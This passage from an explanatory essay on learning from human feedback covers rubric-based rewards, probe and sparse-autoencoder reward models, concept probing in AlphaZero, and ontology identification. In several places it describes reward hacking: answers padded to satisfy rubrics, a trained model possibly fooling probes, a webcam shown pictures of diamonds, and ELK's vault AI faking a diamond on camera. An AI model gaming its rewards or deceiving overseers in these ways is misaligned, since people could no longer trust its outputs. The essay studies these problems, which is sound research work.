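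GPT-4o-mini graded the models during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model. "Later" is the average over the last third of training.

| Test | Best, all criteria | Later, all criteria | Best, half dropped | Later, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hardest questions | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Research questions | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

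Dropping criteria hardly changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a better model than continuing to train with dropout, but finding that point requires the more expensive grader.

This method changes only the optimization pressure. Whichever criteria the program drops, the padded answer in the example still meets all the others and never scores below the short one. Yang and colleagues calculate that, before the rewards are rescaled within each group, dropout only multiplies an answer's average advantage over the others by a constant. Dropout adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Both graders also used rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers improved in ways that the rubrics omit.

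### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), looks for omissions in the rubric before training begins. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate check confirms that the answer has a serious flaw, the model revises the rubric so that this answer loses points, and the search starts again. In their example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the model adds a check for this error.

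A repair can change a rubric's vocabulary by introducing a concept that the original lacked. When rubrics were used to choose the better of two answers in nine sets of comparisons, those written directly by the language model were right 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. The repairs barely increased the number of criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the model described possible flaws without writing the bad answers, so it helped to have a concrete bad answer that had wrongly scored well on the rubric.

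The repairs also helped in training on 2,000 chat requests. For the smallest model, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. These figures correct for answer length, so padding is unlikely to explain the gain. Across three models and five measures, repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases.

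Nobody can list every possible error, so the method still has the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. A criterion that checks whether an answer places Paris in Europe would miss a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower. The same language model wrote the bad answers, confirmed their flaws and repaired the rubrics, so it can add only concepts that it already associates with a bad answer. A labeler who cares about something else would still have to say so.

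## Reducing false claims with features found inside a language model

Grading answers by rubric requires a grader to read every answer, and checking facts takes a lot of work because the grader has to look up each claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce this work by getting the reward signal from inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from these numbers. The labeler still supplies the concept, in this case "this claim is false", but the reward comes from the model's own representation of it.

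They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and wanted to reduce its hallucinations, which are false claims that it states as facts.

### Training probes on another model's labels

Gemma wrote roughly 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The labeler, a larger model called Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, searched the web and marked each claim as supported, not supported or undecided. It checked every claim twice, and claims with conflicting verdicts counted as undecided. Of the five million claims, 23% were not supported.

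One probe trained on these labels finds claims in Gemma's text, and a second estimates the probability that a claim is false. Given one false and one supported claim from new answers, the second probe assigned the false claim the higher probability 94% of the time.

Gemma then received its own false claims, presented as a student's work, and could keep, retract or correct each one. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.

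Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's belief about a claim, partly because the probabilities are well calibrated. About 70% of the claims that a probe rates 70% likely to be false are false. But training fits a probe to whatever in the activations best predicts the labels. This could be Gemma's uncertainty about the claim, or something that tends to accompany errors, such as an exact date next to an obscure name. A probe relying on either could be well calibrated on questions similar to those it was trained on.

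Comparing the probes with Gemma's own ratings gives some evidence that its activations contain more information than it can put into words. When the probes chose among 256 attempts to deal with each false claim, they resolved 34% of the claims they had caught, compared with 22% when the choice was based on Gemma's ratings of the same attempts from 1 to 10. However, the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, so part of their advantage may come from Gemini's standard for a good correction.

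### Turning the scores into rewards

In reinforcement learning, Gemma made 32 attempts to deal with each claim that the probes flagged. The rewards followed these rules:

- An unreadable or badly formatted attempt gets −0.2.
- A vague attempt, or one that mentions the grading, gets 0.
- A correction gets the probability, according to its probe, that the error is fixed. The program limits this to between 0.1 and 0.95, and to at most 0.65 if the correction isn't specific enough.
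- A retraction gets its probe's probability minus an adjustment λ, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 and then multiplied by 0.65.
- Keeping the claim earns nothing.

Suppose Gemma writes that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, when the correct year is 2019. If the probes give a correction and a retraction the same score of 0.8, and λ is zero, the correction earns 0.8 and the retraction earns 0.52. The program raises λ whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the usable attempts.

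Without some pressure of this kind, training would do little to teach the model the harder skill of correcting errors. After 60 training steps, the model resolved 53% of the errors that the probes caught, but corrected only 3%. After 360 steps, it resolved about the same share and corrected 17%.

For the first 300 steps, the probes cost about $3,800 in computing. Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

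### What the 58% reduction consists of

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for the whole system, not just the trained model. While the model writes, the probes check for false claims. When they flag one, the model makes 32 attempts to deal with it, the probes help choose the best, and the system inserts that attempt into the answer before the model continues.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
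|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | another 35% |
| After counting the errors they resolved | 7.4 | another 13% |

The largest part of the reduction is a side effect of the corrections. Once the model had a few of them in its own text, it made fewer errors in the rest of the answer. It also made fewer claims, 59 per answer instead of 64. Running the original model with the same monitoring, but without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of about 31%. Training it to imitate graded examples raised this to 39%.

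Gemini counted the remaining errors with the same instructions and tools that had produced the training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the mistake affects the probes, the rewards and the final score. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and checked more than 500 examples by hand.

Training also made the model worse at keeping correct claims. About 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were correct. The original model kept more than a third of these, but the trained model kept almost none. The reward encouraged this, because keeping a claim earned nothing and the reward probes had been trained only on attempts to deal with false claims. The finished system resolved about 3.1 errors per answer and spoiled about 0.9 correct claims. As with the medical rubrics, training improved what the labeler had asked for but worsened something the labeler hadn't mentioned.

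### Whether the probes still worked after training

A model trained against a probe might learn to fool it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, since the probes were not run on its own activations.

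After training, the researchers compared how the probes performed on activations from the frozen copy and from the trained model. Using the frozen copy's activations to choose the best of 32 attempts, the system corrected 23% of the errors it had caught and properly retracted 33%. Using the trained model's activations, it corrected 23% and properly retracted 32%. The probes therefore still ranked attempts in much the same way, and a deployed system doesn't need to keep the frozen copy.

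This check wouldn't reveal text that fools the probes on both models. Gemini's grades are better evidence on that point. Without any selection among attempts, the share of caught errors that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% before training to 52% after. If the model had mainly learned to fool the probes, Gemini's grades shouldn't have improved this much. Training lasted only 360 steps, though, and Prasad and colleagues say further optimization could change the result.

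### Finding features before naming them

A probe needs labeled examples of every concept. A sparse autoencoder starts without any. This network learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. With x for the activations and z for the strengths of the features, one common version computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

Training sets W, V and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of V is one feature's direction in the activations.

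Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on such features. For a language model with 4,096 activations per layer, their autoencoder has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which can be active at once. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, attached it to the language model's middle layer and discarded the later layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. Labelers give only outcome feedback, which is used to learn the weights, and the features are named after training.

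SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 72.5 for the best other model listed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting weights, the score was still 68.4, so most of the performance doesn't depend on having found meaningful features. They also kept training the layers below the autoencoder. Even with the autoencoder frozen, training on preferences can therefore change what its features respond to, much as joint training causes leakage in a concept bottleneck.

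*SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, selects features by counting. For each feature, the program computes how often it is active in preferred answers and how often in rejected ones. It keeps the 128 features that most favor preferred answers and the 128 that most favor rejected ones. It then measures how far the activations point in each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a score. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right answer, in percent:

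| What the small network receives | Safety | Adversarial requests | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All the activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, so information about the preferences must be spread widely through the activations. A direction can pick up other features that partly point the same way, which makes a measurement along it harder to interpret than the strength of a single feature.

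Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust to distribution shift. They used each reward model to filter a language model's answers, then trained the language model on the answers that remained. Filtering with the selected directions beat filtering with all the activations by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points on the three tests. These differences support their claim, but they are small.

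### How a feature gets its name

To name SARM's features, Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activated each one and asked GPT-4o what they had in common. They named feature 60427, which raises the reward, "ethical considerations". Of the three texts they print for it, one suggests discussing equality and respect, another warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and the third is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The third has little to do with ethics, but all three could come from a polite assistant. If the feature responds to that tone, SARM rewards politeness under the label "ethical considerations".

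Feature 13950, "derogatory and offensive", lowers the reward. Its examples include a mild joke about a bartender and advice to live frugally and use aliases. The name fits the joke loosely and barely fits the advice. Three examples are too few to establish what a feature responds to, but GPT-4o reported no clear exceptions in either case.

A name can also be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to refusals to help with hacking, and the collected texts are all refusals. A language model would probably name it "refusal". Someone who wanted fewer unnecessary refusals might then lower its weight, which would mainly make the reward model more tolerant of help with hacking.

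One way to test a feature's name is to have a language model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of around 0.7 out of 1 on such a test for autoencoders trained on a small Gemma model. This suggests that the names are informative but miss a good deal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the feature most closely associated with safe answers by multiplying its weight by a constant. The rewards of safe answers to safety questions rose, and other rewards hardly changed. This confirms that the feature is active mainly in those answers, but not that the feature is named correctly, because a feature for polite refusals could produce the same pattern.

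### The model's concepts or the tool's

Even a well-named feature might not be one of the model's own concepts. If it were, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find it again. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by changing only the amount of activation data, comparing autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million words or word pieces with one trained on 500 million. They counted two features as the same if each was the other's best match and their directions had a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

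| Training data | Features recovered, BatchTopK autoencoder | Features recovered, ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK and ReLU are two ways of keeping most features inactive. The smaller autoencoder runs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. The features' descriptions sometimes changed too. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the small run was described as being about medical topics such as cancer, and its counterpart as being about mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives.

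The language model was the same in every run, so these differences come from the tool. But some of what the tool finds does come from the model. Earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that autoencoders with different random starting points learn substantially different features, but that these features span similar spaces, even across language models. The features that did not recur carried little information individually.

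A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model represents an answer's formality as f and its length as l. One autoencoder finds these two features, and another finds their sum, f + l, and their difference, f − l. Both pairs describe every answer perfectly. If the reward is 2f, the first autoencoder gives length a weight of zero. The second gives both its features a weight of one, because (f + l) + (f − l) = 2f. Both of those features include length, so length seems to matter. The reward is the same in each case, but whether length seems to affect it depends on which features are used to describe it.

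Autoencoders are trained to give descriptions with few active features, which should often favor one choice over the other. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data eventually find the same features if there is a single best set and training reaches it. It is still unknown whether language models have a single best set. The recovery rates were still rising with more data, and a stricter or looser threshold would change them. For now, a feature that recurs across runs is a better candidate for one of the model's concepts than one found once and given a convincing name.

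### What whole-answer comparisons reward

Named features can also help to find out what a reward model has learned from outcome feedback. An early attempt, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined a small open reward model before and after it trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. GPT-4-turbo labeled every text for 19 features. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. Revel and colleagues then fitted the rewards with a regression:

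reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the number of points the feature adds when the others stay the same. Training raised β for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered it for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had learned the intended feature from the comparisons, but eloquence still added almost 40% as many points as harmlessness.

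In 26% of the pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher reward to the answer people had rejected, down from 43% before training. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the people on only 34% of the pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. The people may have mislabeled some of the pairs it got wrong, or the two models may apply a standard of harmlessness that the people didn't use.

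Revel and colleagues tested an unintended feature more directly by having another model reword about 1% of the pairs in a different tone. Agreement with people's choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 12% when the rewording made the rejected answer more positive. The effect is small, but rewording shouldn't have changed which answer was better.

The regression can only detect features on its list, as with a list of features for a self-driving car. GPT-4-turbo also labeled some features differently than other models did.

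Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used sparse features instead of a list written in advance. They froze two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters, and trained a small adapter on comparisons from UltraFeedback. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken features of an existing autoencoder. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into groups, including one for "alignment" concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety, and one for style, such as punctuation, lists and other formatting.

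They then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

| Adapter's changes | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Switching off style features did about 37 times as much damage per feature as switching off alignment features in the smaller model, and 5.5 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a proxy for quality.

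This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The adapter severely damaged the larger model's ability to solve math problems, while ordinary training on preferences left it intact, so the two methods may have satisfied the preferences in different ways. The result also depends on the automatic descriptions and on a classifier that agreed only moderately with people about some of those descriptions. The result does show that a model can fit these comparisons much better by changing style than by changing anything labeled as honesty.

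### Telling a learner which features must not matter

Someone who sees such a result may want to forbid the learner to use style. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change the style features. The table gives scores in percent on a test of truthfulness, on math problems and on AlpacaEval:

| Model | Truthfulness | Math | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, original | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5 |
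| Smaller, adapter | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Smaller, adapter without style | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Larger, original | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| Larger, adapter | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Larger, adapter without style | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6 |

Forbidding the features labeled "style" made both models more truthful and undid a little of the damage to their general answers. It improved the larger model's math but worsened the smaller model's. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the smaller model also uses its "style" features in calculations. If so, the label was too narrow, and forbidding those features affected more than style.

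Casademunt and colleagues introduced a related method in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the method removes the directions of labeled concepts from a model's activations while the model trains on a new task. If v is such a direction, with length 1, removing it from the activations x gives

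x′ = x − (x · v)v

For example, if x is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), x′ is (3, 0). Suppose a company trains a model to recognize good replies to customers, and all the good replies in its data are also formal, which makes formality a spurious feature. If the company removes the direction for formality, the model can't reduce its errors by relying on formality along that direction, so it has to learn to use something else that the good replies share. The company doesn't need to collect any informal good replies, but it must know that formality is the problem and have found the right direction.

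This is a hard zero like the one for speed in the driving example, but it applies to a direction inside the model. If the direction for accuracy is (0.6, 0.8), removing formality leaves only (0.6, 0), so the model loses the larger part of a concept it should have used.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes changing the updates to the model's weights and leaving the activations alone. Training then can't strengthen the link between formality and good replies, but the model can still use whatever it knew about formality before. The method also finds the direction from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, so the labeler doesn't have to name the concept. But formality would go along with good replies in the same way if customers really did want formal ones, so the company can't tell from its data alone whether the link is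 spurious.

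## Chess: human concepts in a system that was never taught them

Language models learn from human writing, so it isn't surprising that their activations contain human concepts such as formality. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without human games. It played against itself, starting with random moves, and had only the rules and the result of each game to learn from. It became stronger than any human player, and its training shows which concepts a learner acquires when no labeler supplies them.

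AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict game results and the moves the search favored.

### Probing for human concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether probes could read human chess concepts from the network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had written formulas for properties such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 simpler concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

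For each concept, they trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games:

estimate of the concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations in one layer. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so the probe itself does little computation. The researchers repeated this for all 20 layers and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. They scored most probes on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

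Probes could detect many of the concepts, including some complex ones. Once training had reached 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer on predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly.

A network can contain a concept without using it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result, v, from the human concepts c₁, c₂ and so on:

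v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Otherwise, this is the weighted sum from the driving example, with features that people chose and weights fitted to a machine's judgments. When the features were just the differences in the number of pawns, knights and so on, the weights had approached the values in chess books after about 128,000 steps.

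The revised version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) averages results over three training runs. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space began to matter by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed after step 8,000 and gained much more weight from step 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero and also thought that it had learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later.

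### What the probes missed

Most of the concepts that probes predicted poorly concerned pawns, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same color as a bishop. This may be partly a result of the method, since there are usually more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe that can use only a few activations may not be able to account for them all.

Other concepts, such as Stockfish's measures of threats and of imbalances in material, were readable in early layers but much less so in later ones. The later layers may discard this information or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. For most other concepts, the scores stopped improving around the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list mainly covers what the earlier layers compute. They also looked for patterns in the activations without using a list, but could not explain most of those they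 found in later layers.

Some mismatches came from how people had defined the concepts. White could take Black's queen in all 12 of the positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's evaluation. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately.

As with the probes for false claims, a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept.

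### Searching for concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list. They define a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it chose and others it rejected. The researchers look for a v with few nonzero entries that satisfies, at each step t of the lines,

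v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ are the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. If the chosen line avoids something, the inequality is reversed. A labeler's preference between two drives restricts the reward weights in the same way, but here AlphaZero's search takes the labeler's place.

To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results in two ways:

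- Another network had to be able to learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- The concept had to be new. They tried to reconstruct v from directions found in grandmasters' games, and then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

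Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter only requires that a concept fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a concept with an error of 0.50 for human games and 0.49 for AlphaZero's would pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that people lack the concept.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

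The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives these scores without saying whose they are:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error should be at least 0.32 for eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the average gain is less certain than reported.

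The grandmasters' training also had no control group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved as well, by learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players of this strength, who look for such moves anyway. When they taught the other network, they did include a control, a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The network trained on a concept's positions did better than this copy even on random positions, so it had learned something more general than the concept, and the grandmasters may have too.

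The puzzles also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as good chess for a person. AlphaZero's training gives it no reason to win quickly or to keep the position simple. Human players get tired and run short of time, so they often choose a safer move, or one that a human opponent will find hard to answer. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible choices.

### What human concepts leave out

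In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the defenses around Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from zero to two correct answers out of four.

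A queen is usually counted as 9 points, and a knight and a bishop as 6 together. A labeler who judged moves by material would score the trade as a 3-point loss for White, and a learner trained on that judgment would avoid the sacrifice. Adding king safety to the labeler's criteria might not help, since the labeler would also have to notice what the small pawn move had changed. Even an expert labeler can therefore reject a better move by judging it only with familiar concepts.

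AlphaZero's concept may not be missing from the human vocabulary. Schut and colleagues say that its elements are known and that their combination in these positions is new, but they can't say exactly what the positions have in common. AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in how much weight it gives to material, space and activity in a particular position. If so, a list of human features could be adequate, but the weights or the rule for combining the features could still mislead a learner.

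The probing results are more encouraging for feedback on features. A learner that would acquire the concepts of material and king safety anyway loses little if a labeler asks it to represent them. The results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. But asking a learner to represent human concepts restricts it much less than requiring it to use only those concepts. In the bird experiment, accuracy rose when the model learned the attributes as a side task and fell when it had to base every decision on them alone.

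Learners with similar concepts can still make different choices. After one common opening, two of four AlphaZero training runs assigned about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two assigned almost as much to another. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

### Sutton's case against built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge of a problem into a learning system helps at first but holds it back in the long run. Progress levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of cheaper computing overtakes it. In chess, a program based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that researchers should build in methods of discovery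 rather than "how we think we think".

AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument well, since it beat programs full of handwritten chess knowledge. The human concepts found inside it are also consistent with the argument, because Sutton objects to researchers building concepts in, not to systems learning them.

One reply is that chess has a known objective. The rules determine who has won, so more computing produces more evidence about which moves work. No such rule determines whether a drive was comfortable or an answer helpful, and search cannot discover this without information from people. Schut and colleagues similarly say that new knowledge is easier to check in chess than in science or medicine.

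This reply justifies human feedback about the goal, but not human advice about how to reach it. "Checkmate the opponent" states the goal of chess, while "control the center" is advice that a strong player sometimes ignores. Rubrics often mix goals with advice. A criterion against needless, risky tests describes something close to what a patient wants, but mentioning a particular fact that a rubric requires may only be a sign of a good answer. People can also express a goal by comparing outcomes, so the need for human feedback doesn't by itself show that the feedback should be about features.

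Researchers dispute how far Sutton's lesson extends to language models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all a system needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is involved. Language models are a difficult case for the hard reading because the text they learn from contains a vast amount of human knowledge.

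### New words for concepts that aren't shared

Schut and colleagues taught by example because they had no words for AlphaZero's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining such words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. It argues that a familiar label such as "sentiment" encourages people to assume that a model's concept matches their own, and that a new word reminds them that it may not.

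The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each training example has a request containing the new word and two answers, one marked as better. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's Gemma model never met the length requirements in the test when requests used "ensure", but many of its answers did when they used the new word.

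The second experiment was about diversity. Gemma had repeated attempts to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten attempts 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 attempts. A new word was then trained on pairs in which the better answer differed from earlier ones. The word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly raised its chance of success.

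These results show that a new word can make a model act on a request it would otherwise ignore. But length and diversity already have ordinary names, so the results don't show that people and machines can exchange concepts that only one side has. In a third experiment, which comes closer to showing this, Gemma rated its own answers and the researchers trained a word for whatever the high-rated ones had in common. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave an effusive one, and when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma rated the two kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average, so the word captured some of its standard, including the low ratings it often gave to refusals.

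Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, and they reject the view that larger models will come to share human concepts without such help. AlphaZero provides some support for their expectation, since its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's early in training and then less like it. But most of the human concepts that probes found in AlphaZero could still be read at the end of training.

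The new words also depend on outcome feedback, because their meaning comes entirely from which answers are marked as better in the training data. If the better answers in the diversity data had also been longer, the word for diversity could have come to mean "longer". People can't choose the examples or notice such a mistake for a concept they don't yet have. Schut and colleagues could let AlphaZero's search choose the examples, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

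## A diamond-making machine: goals stated in concepts the learner does not share

The rules of chess define winning in terms of pieces and squares, and AlphaZero received these concepts with the rules. Outside games, people have to state goals in their own concepts, and the learner may describe the world in different ones. Ontology identification is the task of finding a person's concepts in the learner's description of the world.

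### A goal defined by carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a well-known thought experiment about a machine that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. (Arbital was a website of articles on mathematics and AI alignment.) Diamond is a useful test because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so the goal doesn't require defining happiness or fairness. The machine is also assumed to have unlimited computing power, which sets aside engineering questions.

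The programmers still face two problems. First, they may not know what the world is ultimately made of. If they define carbon by the six protons in its nucleus, they have to say what a proton is, and a definition in terms of quarks could fail if quarks consist of something else. Second, even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the machine's model of the world.

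Suppose the machine considers every computer program that could predict what its webcam will record, and relies on the programs that predict best. The programmers can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the webcam's signal, but not its internal workings. The program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but in an unknown format, so no general rule can extract the number of diamonds. If the programmers reward the machine when its webcam records images of diamonds, it can earn the reward by holding pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

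The machine's designers could instead fix the format of its hypotheses in advance. If they know about atoms but not nuclei, they might allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, each with a number for its element and a list of the atoms bound to it. The machine can then measure diamond by counting the atoms of type 6 (carbon) whose list contains exactly four atoms of type 6.

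But real atoms have parts, and sooner or later the machine will see the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses allow this. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer. It isn't clear what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make much diamond.

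As with the hard zero in the driving example, a learner that has ruled out the truth has to explain accurate evidence in some other way.

Common sense suggests that the machine should identify carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons, and count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has proposed a formula for it. According to the article, the problem will probably arise long before a machine discovers new physics. A practical system would use the concept of wings to design aircraft and of atoms to do chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

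### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case that does not involve new physics. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate these judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

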